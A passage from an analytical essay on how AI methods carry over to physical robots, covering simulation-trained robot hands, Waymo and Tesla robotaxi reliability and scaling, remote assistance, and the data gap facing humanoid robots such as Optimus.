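The sensor arrangements matter as much as the success rates. In the best results, a modified cube reported the angles of its faces over Bluetooth, while three cameras tracked its position. The version in the last row used the cameras for both, but the researchers had to cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the angles could be worked out from the images. In both cases, the hand sat in a cage where a motion-capture system tracked its fingertips.

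The success rate on the full scramble is low partly because the task is long. If every move were equally likely to succeed, a hand that completed all 43 moves one time in five would get about 96% of moves right, failing about once in 27 moves. To finish 99 times in 100, it could fail only about once in 4,300 moves.

### Why touch is hard to simulate

The simulation gap is the drop in performance when a system trained in a simulator has to work in the physical world. Akkaya and colleagues measured it on an easier task, turning a solid block to a series of target positions, up to 50 in a row. A version trained with hand-chosen variation averaged 42.5 targets in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The best version, trained with the widest automatic variation, averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand, a much smaller gap.

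Much of the difficulty comes from contact. A fingertip one millimetre above the cube exerts no force on it, but a fingertip that touches it can spin it or knock it over, so a tiny error in position can greatly change how the cube moves. The vision system's estimates of the real cube's position were off by about 6 millimetres.

Friction adds another sudden change, because a surface holds until the sideways force passes some limit and then slips. The limit depends on pressure, dust and wear, and can differ between two points on the same fingertip.

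Soft materials also change shape under load. A rubber fingertip flattens against the cube, which changes the contact area and the grip. The cube flexes too, and its 26 visible pieces press and rub against one another. Calculating all this in detail would be far too slow for thousands of years of practice, so the simulator treated the pieces as rigid blocks that could overlap slightly. The first simulated cube had perfectly square pieces and jammed too easily, so the researchers had to bevel their edges to make it turn properly.

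The real robot hand also changes over time. When the team reran a network from their earlier work on their updated equipment, its average score on the block task fell from 18.8 to 4.0. Chess doesn't have this kind of distribution shift, because wear on a piece doesn't change how it moves.

OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020, a year after it published the cube result. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on the hand, said in a 2021 podcast interview that the company's methods made enormous progress wherever data was plentiful, and that a lack of data had held robotics back. Hardly any of the project's 13,000 years of practice involved a real object. The closure is weaker evidence than the test results, because OpenAI also said that other research was moving faster, and a company can drop a project that is working if it has a better use for the staff.

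### Where simulation works better

Simulation has worked much better for robots that walk or fly. A drone in open air touches nothing, and the forces on it change smoothly with the speed of its rotors. A small error in the simulator therefore usually causes only a small error in flight, which the drone can quickly correct. In 2023, a drone that researchers at the University of Zurich had trained mostly in simulation beat human champions in races.

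A walking robot touches the ground only with its feet, and a foot can usually land a few centimetres from the ideal spot. Most of what the robot has to move is its own body, whose weight and shape its designers know. A robot hand has to control objects whose weight, surface and moving parts may be new to it.

Some handling tasks are forgiving too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Dynamic Object Manipulation on Conveyor Systems via Optimization Path Shaping*, trained a robot arm to pick up objects from a moving belt, mainly using simulated demonstrations. The position of every object is known in a simulation, so a planning program could work out good movements, which the robot learned to copy. The robot then collected tableware in a real canteen for seven days and succeeded in 97.2% of more than 10,000 attempts, although the researchers had recorded no demonstrations there.

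They found that their simulator handled collisions well enough for this task, and that the larger problem was that simulated objects did not look real. Their system therefore used 3D measurements as well as colour. Early in training they added heavy noise to the colours, which pushed the network to rely on shape, and then gradually removed the noise.

The canteen robot's success rate of 97.2% per attempt is close to the 96% per move estimated for the cube. The canteen robot was usable at that rate because dropping one plate doesn't affect the next, but the hand usually failed the full scramble because a single drop ends the whole attempt. The canteen result is also much better established, with thousands of attempts instead of ten, but it covers only one kind of movement and gives little reason to expect success with objects that have to be turned, squeezed or taken apart.

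### What carried over from games

OpenAI trained the hand with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and in-house software it had used for Dota 2. That part of the method moved from a video game to a physical machine with fairly few changes, which supports the view that general learning methods will spread from one field to another.

The robot hand lacked the conditions that had made the method easy to apply to Dota 2. The game supplied an exact simulator and a complete list of what the player was allowed to see. For the hand, the team had to build an approximate simulator, compensate for its errors with months of varied practice, and install cameras and sensors to track the cube. The reward was also easy to calculate only in simulation, where the computer always had the cube's exact position.

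A forecaster in 2019 who reasoned from Dota 2 to robot hands would have been right about the algorithm but much too optimistic about the results. The amount of practice would also have been a poor guide, since the hand had about a third as much as OpenAI Five and far more than any person could get. Better guides would have been how closely the practice resembled the real task and how many moves in a row had to go right.

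## Driverless taxis, from one city to many

OpenAI had to train its robot hand in simulation, partly because it had hardly any recordings of real hands doing the task. Developers of self-driving cars could record as much ordinary driving as they liked, yet Waymo did not begin carrying the general public with nobody in the driver's seat until 2020. It now sells more than 500,000 rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026).

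### What a driverless car has to do

The work has four parts. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

Suppose a cyclist is riding towards a parked van. A driverless taxi has to detect both, predict that the cyclist will swing out around the van, decide to slow down, and brake smoothly. If it detects the cyclist a second late, it has a second less for the steps that follow.

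Some systems combine prediction and planning. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes one, a Waymo research model. It takes the positions, speeds, lane lines and traffic lights from the last five seconds of a scene and predicts the movements of eight road users at once over the next eleven seconds. It works much like a language model, but generates small movements one after another instead of words.

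### Why driving suited machine learning

Traffic rules make other people more predictable. A driver waiting at a red light will probably stay there, so the system can concentrate on the few who might not. Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps showing the lanes and signals ahead.

The supply of demonstrations is even more unusual. Drago Anguelov, who leads AI research at Waymo, said in a 2021 talk that a car on the road records tens or hundreds of other people doing the task it is learning. Many other kinds of robot have nothing comparable.

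Baniodeh and colleagues estimated how useful these free demonstrations are by training models only on the movements of other road users, then testing how well the models predicted the path of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of watching others were about as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars and sensors, so footage from other dashboard cameras might be less useful.

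In the same talk, Anguelov said that reliably handling cases with "almost no examples" was still an open research problem. Waymo therefore supplemented machine learning with knowledge from human experts. Even a task with an enormous amount of data can have little data on rare cases.

When a driverless taxi can't determine how to proceed on a city street, it can usually stop and request help. Waymo's remote staff can tell the car which lane to take or draw a path for it to follow, and the car then does the driving. This remote assistance differs from teleoperation, in which a person steers the car from a distance.

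### The march of nines

In October 2025, Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving had taken a decade, and Karpathy replied that it still wasn't finished. He described progress as a "march of nines". The first nine is a system that works 90% of the time, the second is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and each takes about as much work as the one before.

The table applies this to mistakes per mile. The last column assumes 13,500 miles of driving a year, which is typical for an American.

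| Nines | Miles without a mistake | Average distance between mistakes | Average time between mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 miles | A quarter of a day |
| 2 | 99% | 100 miles | 3 days |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 miles | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 99.99% | 10,000 miles | 9 months |
| 5 | 99.999% | 100,000 miles | 7 years |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1,000,000 miles | 74 years |

Patel put the human rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years. These figures are inconsistent for an ordinary driver, who would take about thirty years to drive 400,000 miles, but both imply that human reliability is between five and six nines.

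The table also shows why Karpathy's near-perfect ride in 2014 misled him. A car that makes a mistake every 100 miles has a 90% chance of getting through a ten-mile trip without one. A passenger would need a few dozen trips to tell that car apart from one with five nines of reliability.

Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there, though he said he did not know the exact number. At that rate, each nine takes 20 to 30 months, and going from the first to the fifth takes roughly seven to ten years, which fits the history well.

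A constant amount of work per nine is hard to reconcile with the long-tail formula, in which each tenfold cut in errors multiplies the data needed (by 100 if a = 2). Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million. Its total passed 200 million by August 2026. At a = 2, going from 20 million to 200 million miles would cut errors only about threefold, or half a nine. So if Waymo has improved by more than that since 2020, most of the gain probably came from better models, simulation and deliberate searches for rare cases.

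### Rare events in a large fleet

Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in a February 2025 interview that something a driver might experience once in a lifetime happens to Waymo's fleet every week or every month. The fleet has since grown. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about 360,000 miles a day. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year for sixty years covers 810,000 miles, so the California fleet drives a lifetime's worth of miles about every two days.

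Waymo has recordings of events that no individual driver could collect. But a car has to handle each event safely before anybody can learn from the recording.

A car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was involved in such an event in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but in this case it caused further harm.

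California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had misrepresented what had happened. Investors had once valued the company at $30 billion, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. Uber, Lyft and Apple had already given up their own self-driving projects.

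Driverless taxis also fail in ordinary situations. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children on or off. The rule is simple and most people follow it, but Austin's school district counted about twenty occasions in the 2025–26 school year when Waymo cars passed its stopped buses. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem.

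By March 2026, two federal agencies were investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, as Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reported. The agencies were the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. San Francisco officials were also worried about stalled cars, which police officers or firefighters sometimes had to deal with.

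The school bus cases are hard to explain with a simple version of the data-scarcity argument. Waymo knew about the situation, could record more examples and could write the rule into its software, yet its cars still made mistakes. The hard part may be recognising when the rule applies, for instance when a bus is half hidden or its sign is just coming out.

### Would more data be enough?

Forecasters who expect progress to continue often point to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that describe how error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. Baniodeh and colleagues looked for these laws in driving.

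Their dataset covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all with a trained Waymo driver at the wheel. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven different computing budgets. For each budget C they found the model size N and the number of training examples D that gave the lowest error:

N ∝ C^0.63

D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing power, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide a computing budget, not how quickly errors fall with more data, so they are not comparable to the exponent in Hutter's formula.

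The lowest achievable error (L) fitted a different curve:

L = k × C^(-b) + L∞

The first term shrinks as computing power grows, but L∞ is a floor. Some of that floor may come from real uncertainty, since nobody can be sure whether a pedestrian at a kerb will step out. A car can still drive safely despite such uncertainty by slowing down. The researchers suspected that their limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified scene descriptions also contributed to the floor.

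A model that predicts recorded driving well may still drive badly once its own errors compound. The researchers therefore let the models drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. A model failed if it caused a collision or if the distance it travelled differed greatly from the human driver's. Models with larger training budgets failed less often.

That is encouraging, because earlier studies had often found little connection between predicting well and driving well. But the researchers warned that their range of budgets was too narrow to establish a law. The test also counts excessive caution and a collision as one failure each, so it is a poor measure of how quickly the most dangerous mistakes disappear.

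The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, and they needed more data for their size. The researchers suggested that this was partly because most driving is uneventful and adds little, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres. They cited a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which used 30,000 hours of driving sorted into 23 kinds of scenario and found large gains from including more of the rare ones.

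The simulated car also shows how repeated attempts can help even when a mistake, such as a collision, cannot be undone, because the car could compare many plans before moving. Every tenth of a second, it generated 128 possible paths, chose one close to the average of the others while favouring progress, and followed that path for only a tenth of a second.

### Tesla's larger dataset

Tesla provides a rough test of whether a large quantity of driving data is enough. Its customers' cars have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software, far more than Waymo's fleet. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also have radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Cameras are cheaper, but the software has to estimate distances from images.

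Tesla began offering taxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and human supervisors, and started driverless operation in January 2026. The service grew slowly at first. In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 miles without a supervisor (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). A month later, it still only appeared that the whole Austin fleet was running without supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The total passed one million miles by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and 3.1 million by 18 October (TecnoAndroid, *Robotaxi Tesla*).

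In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that it did not say whether they included supervised driving. Waymo's fleet figures come from a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras |
| Autonomous miles | More than 200 million by August 2026 | 3.1 million without a supervisor by 18 October 2026 |
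| Taxi fleet | At least 3,800 in September 2026 | More than 1,300 in December 2026, from crowd-sourced data |
| Places served | 15 markets in December 2026 | Seven markets in October 2026, one of them with safety drivers |

Tesla is well behind Waymo despite having recorded far more driving. This suggests that the amount of data is not the main obstacle, and that sensors, maps and careful work on rare cases matter a great deal. But Waymo also started years earlier and accepted much higher costs per car, which may explain part of its lead. Karpathy still thinks Tesla's approach will be easier to expand, and Tesla's rapid growth since the summer is some evidence for his view.

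Tesla's safety record is harder to judge. According to TecnoAndroid, the company reported no injuries in its 3.1 million driverless miles and estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. If that estimate were right, the chance of no injury crashes would be about 1 in 9,000 for cars only as safe as human drivers. But the estimate is Tesla's own, and the cars have mostly avoided situations where people get badly hurt. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that the median speed before the 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data was 1 mile an hour, and that none happened on a highway. Only 113,000 of the driverless miles were in rain, and NHTSA was looking into complaints that the cars had exceeded speed limits near schools.

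### New cities, countries and climates

Waymo served Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. By March 2026 it had added seven more cities, all in the previous year according to Liberal.gr. By September it had also added Nashville, Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

Counts for September range from 13 to 15. Herger gives 13 metropolitan areas, but the breakdown he reproduces lists 14, and he adds that counting San José separately from San Francisco would make 15. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gives 14. The count also depends on when a city is considered open. Waymo began gradually admitting riders in San Diego and Tampa at the beginning of September, but its *From the road* (2026) gives 14 October as the date they opened to everyone.

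On any of these counts, expansion has become much faster. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took fifteen years to reach its first three cities, then less than two more to reach the next eleven. It announced plans for Tampa in November 2025 and was carrying members of the public there less than ten months later. In that time it also had to arrange permits and depots and map the city, so the software itself may have needed less time. Waymo could not have expanded this quickly if its system had to learn each city from scratch.

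The new services are still small. The operating areas in Herger's list total about 1,600 square miles, less than 0.05% of U.S. land area. Four of the cities had only dozens of cars each, and the original three cities had more than two thirds of the fleet.

Most of the cities are also warm. Snow hides lane markings, lengthens braking distances and can cover sensors. Waymo described it as a continuing challenge in October 2025. Denver is the only city on the list with regular heavy snow, so it is a better test of distribution shift than another city in Texas or Florida.

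Freeways also proved difficult, although a ranking of roads by structure alone would have put them first, since they have no crossings, cyclists or oncoming traffic. Hubbard reports that Waymo stopped using them for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. According to FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*, the company announced another withdrawal in November after several traffic incidents. One likely reason for the difficulty is that stopping is a worse fallback on a freeway, because a car stopped in a fast lane creates a new danger.

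Waymo's plans to expand abroad would test its system on larger differences between cities. In 2025 it began collecting data in Tokyo with human drivers, and that October it announced plans to carry passengers in London in 2026. Traffic in both cities drives on the left, unlike in the cities on the September list, which were all American.

Wayve, a British company, makes a system that learns to drive directly from sensor data, without the detailed maps that Waymo uses. In 2025 the company said that its system, developed mainly in Britain, drove as well in the United States as in Britain after about 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks. That is roughly a thousandth of the data in Waymo's scaling study.

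This is good evidence that most of what a car learns in one country is useful in another, even when people there drive on the other side of the road. But Wayve used its own measure of performance, and a safety driver was in the car. Five hundred hours may be enough to match a system that still needs a safety driver, but the rare local situations a car must handle before that driver can be removed would hardly appear in that time. At 25 miles an hour, 500 hours is 12,500 miles, too few to measure reliability beyond the fourth nine.

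### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo cars and human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver, and used human crash rates in the same cities as the benchmark. The Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper on 7.1 million miles had also found fewer injury crashes.

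The researchers worked for or with Waymo, which is a reason for caution, although companies must report such crashes to the federal government and outsiders can check the reports. There were also few serious crashes, so the 85% figure is much less certain than it looks. Still, it is hard to explain the whole difference by luck or how the researchers counted.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to allow one, and Waymo had driven 200 million. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in June 2025 that the real challenge in driving everywhere was less the technology than building confidence that it could handle any situation. A company would naturally prefer that explanation, but the shortfall in miles gives it some support.

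California's figures are more recent but narrower in scope. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although it drove 18% further. Hubbard calculates the third-quarter rate as 6.0 collisions per million miles. This rate is not comparable with police statistics for human drivers, because the state counts every contact, however slight, while people seldom report minor scrapes.

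Critics object that Waymo chooses where its cars drive. Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same cities partly answers this objection, because both face similar traffic and streets. But the comparison provides no evidence about mountain roads, heavy snow or towns that Waymo does not serve. The results support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, which is narrower than the claim that they can replace drivers everywhere.

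### How much the cars depend on remote staff

The other objection is that people are still doing some of the work. Karpathy suspected that companies had moved the human out of sight rather than removing them. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or once every 204 miles and about four times for every hundred rides.

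If each stop took five minutes of a remote worker's time, the total would be about 150 hours of work a day. At an average of 20 miles an hour, the cars were driving for about 18,000 hours a day, so remote staff would be active for less than 1% of the driving time. Cars may also get advice without stopping, which would raise the share, but it would have to be many times higher before the staff were in effect driving the cars.

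In the same figures, the number of nines depends heavily on what counts as a failure. About 99.5% of miles had no stop for assistance, which is between two and three nines. More than 99.999% had no collision of any kind, which is more than five nines. There were about 800 stops for every collision. If nobody had answered, most of those stops would probably have left the car stuck rather than led to a crash, but a taxi service whose cars got stuck that often would soon fail.

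A good fallback therefore let Waymo start a useful service well before its cars could manage alone. Forecasters who look only at the crash rate will overestimate what the software can do without people. They will also underestimate how soon automation can be useful if they insist on full independence. Tesla's cars also need human help. In the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) points to five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports and questions whether the cars are as autonomous as Tesla claims.

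Waymo's rate of remote assistance did not fall between the second and third quarters, even though its collision rate dropped by about 40%. If the assistance rate still does not fall, the company will need more remote staff as its cars drive more miles. These staff also help cars that are earning nothing, because 47.9% of the miles in the third quarter were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second.

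Waymo's business is still small compared with ordinary taxis. At 500,000 rides a week, it would complete about 26 million a year, or 0.2% of the 13.5 billion trips that Liberal.gr gives for Uber in 2025. In 2018 Waymo made agreements that would have allowed it to buy up to 82,000 vehicles from Jaguar and Chrysler, so a shortage of cars does not explain why its fleet is only 3,800. This supports Bouchard's suspicion that something has held Waymo back, but the empty miles suggest that demand and cost are now part of the reason, at least in California.

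Remote assistance also depends on cars needing help at different times, and an average rate of requests doesn't show what happens when many need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo said that its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and that so many requests came at once that responses were delayed. Cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply an average of slightly more than one stop for assistance per minute across the state. If 500 cars requested help within ten minutes, staff would receive requests at about forty times that rate.

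## From cars to household robots

When Elon Musk announced a humanoid robot in August 2021, he described Tesla's cars as robots on wheels and said it made sense to put the same technology into a human shape. The project is the most direct test of whether success at driving carries over to messier physical work. Tesla also has a strong incentive to make the technology carry over, because it has already paid for the computers and engineers.

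### What the cars and the robot share

Like Tesla's cars, the robot, called Optimus, uses cameras to see and neural networks to turn images into movements. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Tesla announced that its training computers would reach 400 megawatts by the end of the year and serve both cars and humanoids. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, Tesla also plans to give Optimus its AI5 chip, the successor to the one in its current cars, in 2027.

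The data did not carry over. On an earnings call that month, Musk said the big difference was that Optimus has no "vast fleet" to gather training data from. Tesla could collect driving data from customers who were driving anyway, but nobody was already using a humanoid robot to do the washing-up. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away* reports that Optimus also learns from the car fleet's data. That data may help it recognise and walk around objects, but street footage contains almost nothing about how to hold a plate.

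A household robot also has to move differently from a car. A car's software controls steering and speed, and is designed to avoid contact with anything except the road. The Optimus hand that Tesla presented in 2024 can move in 22 separate ways and has to touch objects to be useful. Tesla's executives still call the hands the hardest part of the design.

### What Optimus has done

In April 2024 Musk said that Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year. By July he had moved the date to 2025, with high production for other companies "hopefully" in 2026 (Morris 2024, *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*). In January 2025 he said Tesla would build 10,000 of the robots that year. A year later he admitted that none was doing useful work, according to Electrek. The same month he told the World Economic Forum that some were already doing simple factory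 tasks, according to *От заводских конвейеров до домашних дел*, a reader's post on the Russian science site Naked Science. Both statements could be true if the simple tasks were only practice.

Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had started producing its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in Fremont, California. It gave no number of robots or price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The first robots will collect training data. Musk expects to start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027. In December he gave about the same date for large-scale production, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

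In demonstrations, Optimus has stirred a pot, vacuumed, swept, torn off kitchen paper and put bags in a bin, according to Actualno's *Роботът на Tesla Optimus ще може да мие чинии до 18 месеца*. It has also folded a shirt. In November 2026 it handed out packets of snacks at a robotics conference in Austin, but IBTimes UK reports that a person was controlling it remotely. Musk now predicts that Optimus will be able to wash, dry and put away dishes within 12 to 18 months. He says no humanoid robot can yet do this on its own.

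By December 2026, Tesla had shown that it could build the robot, but had given outsiders little evidence that the robot could do housework unaided. Five years is not long compared with the eleven Waymo took to open its self-driving service to the general public. But the results so far count against the idea that work on cars would give Tesla a large head start.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the data shortage in an August 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest robot dataset of the kind he considered contained about one year of recordings.

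Goldberg credits the conversion to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, and does not spell out the steps. A rough version is easy to reconstruct. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about three quarters of an English word. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion of them, and a typical adult reads about 250 words a minute:

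15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion words ÷ 250 words a minute = 45 billion minutes

45 billion minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes a year ≈ 86,000 years

The calculation assumes a person who reads 24 hours a day, so a year of robot data must also mean 8,760 hours. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful. In an interview with UC Berkeley News, republished as The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg described the 100,000 years as text alone, without images.

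His narrow definition of robot data requires video together with the commands that moved the robot, so a film of somebody folding a towel by hand doesn't qualify. Developers usually get both the video and the commands by teleoperation, repeating a task such as folding a towel while a computer records the position of every motor.

### How long the gap would take to close

Goldberg wrote that at current rates of collection, a robot dataset to match ChatGPT's would be ready in 100,000 years. That assumes collection never speeds up. Suppose developers collect one year of data in the first year, and g times as much in each year as in the year before. After n years they have:

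(g^n - 1) / (g - 1) years of data

If collection doubles annually (g = 2), the total passes 100,000 after about 17 years. If it grows tenfold annually, it takes about 6.

The starting figure is also out of date. It fits the roughly 10,000 hours of data on which Physical Intelligence said it had trained its first general-purpose robot model in 2024. In 2025 the Chinese company AgiBot released a public dataset of about a million demonstrations, but most were short, and they totaled only about 3,000 hours. In November 2025 the American company Generalist announced a collection of 270,000 hours and said it was adding 10,000 a week. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, had collected 22 years of data from its package-sorting machines.

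| Collection | Who reports the size | Hours | Years (hours ÷ 8,760) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot's public dataset, 2025 | AgiBot | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Physical Intelligence's first general model, 2024 | Physical Intelligence | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Ambi's package sorting, over four years | Goldberg | 193,000 | 22 |
| Generalist's collection, November 2025 | Generalist | 270,000 | 31 |

Every figure comes from someone connected with the organisation that collected the data. Generalist describes its collection as "manipulation data", a broader category than video paired with a robot's motor commands, so the increase from 1 year to 31 years probably overstates the growth.

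Ten thousand hours a week is about 59 years of data annually. Starting from that rate changes the answer a lot if growth is slow, but much less if it is fast.

| Data collected in the first year | No growth | Doubling annually | Tenfold growth annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100,000 years | 17 years | 6 years |
| 59 years | 1,700 years | 11 years | 4 years |

So the growth rate matters far more than the 100,000 figure, and nobody has measured it for long enough to extrapolate confidently. Doubling would be hard but not absurd. In the final year before reaching the target, developers would have to collect about 60,000 years of data, which would take nearly 200,000 robots or recording devices running eight hours a day.

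Musk wants Tesla to build between 10,000 and 20,000 robots and have them practise in what he calls an Optimus Academy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Ten thousand robots practising eight hours a day would take 30 years to produce 100,000 years of data, while 20,000 practising day and night would take five.

Musk calls this practice "self-play", the term for how AlphaZero learned chess. Twenty thousand robots each trying something once a minute would make about 330 attempts a second, a quarter of the rate at which AlphaZero played training games. That is a respectable rate, but household tasks are harder to score and reset than chess games. The rules of chess determine who won, and software can reset the board instantly. When a robot practises cleaning a greasy pan, someone or something has to judge whether the pan is clean and then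 make it dirty again for the next attempt.

There is also no particular reason to think a robot needs 100,000 years of data. Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles come to about 900 years of driving at 25 miles an hour, and its cars already work without drivers in more than a dozen cities. Every billion miles that Tesla's customers drive with its software adds about 4,600 years, yet Tesla's taxi service is still behind Waymo's. If a household robot had to learn a hundred tasks separately and each took 900 years of data, it would need 90,000 years, which is close to Goldberg's figure. But household tasks have a lot in common, and most allow more mistakes than driving does.

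### Is an hour of robot data worth an hour of reading?

Goldberg's conversion depends on how fast people read. If everyone read twice as fast, the gap would shrink to 50,000 years, although neither dataset would have changed.

Counting the raw information gives a very different result. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models train on, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. A child that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so about 320 hours of looking would provide as much data as the models' training text, and a single robot with good cameras could collect that in two weeks.

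Hours of recording can greatly overstate how much useful data a robot dataset contains. One frame of video is nearly identical to the next, and most of what a camera records in a kitchen is irrelevant to the task. The hundredth recording of the same towel being folded adds very little. People write text to tell somebody something, so an hour of reading covers far more subjects than an hour of towel-folding video.

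Other considerations favour the robot. A recording of a robot shows exactly which movement followed which image, which is what the system has to learn, whereas most text about housework only describes the work. Many developers also now build on models pretrained on web images and text. These models can already recognise a mug, so the robot data mainly has to teach movement. It is unclear how much this reduces the robot data needed. But Goldberg thinks the conversion is too generous to robots and that they will need more than 100,000 years of data, because physical skill is more complex than language.

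A better unit would be the number of different objects, rooms and tasks, because a system learns most from situations that are new to it. An hour in an unfamiliar house would then count for more than a week in the laboratory, but companies seldom report their data that way.

### The missing sense of touch

Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that most developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. If he is right, collecting more of it will help little.

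His argument starts with the three great successes of learning from large datasets: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he says, the system learned from signals that engineers had already put into a useful form. Speech software cuts sound into short frames and splits them into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had worked out what a listener needs to hear, and developed these methods to carry voices over crowded lines. Writing and photography likewise let people record and send language and images long before anyone trained a neural network on them. No comparable technology can record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else.

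Brooks then describes how much people rely on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match and takes about four times as long.

Video doesn't record force or touch, and teleoperation usually records little of either. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that the person controlling the robot can't feel forces at its wrists, can do little with the fingers except open and close them, and gets no sense of touch. Holson guesses that this limits precision to between one and three centimetres. That is precise enough for towels and T-shirts, which helps explain why so many demonstrations involve laundry. Brooks concludes that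 the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

The match film supports a weaker conclusion than his. The woman did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand, and a robot that took half a minute to strike a match would still be useful for many jobs. But unlike a robot trained on video, she had learned the task with full sensation. The historical part of the argument is also suggestive, but three successes that all used prepared signals don't prove the preparation was necessary.

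People who train robots on video have a partial answer. Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, says that because its robots have roughly human bodies and see from a human viewpoint, they can learn directly from video of people. Tesla uses video from cameras on workers' helmets and backpacks. Christian Hubicki, who directs a robotics laboratory at Florida A&M and Florida State universities, told Business Insider that several camera angles probably capture details such as the positions of finger joints. That addresses the objection that video is imprecise, but video still doesn't measure how hard the fingers press.

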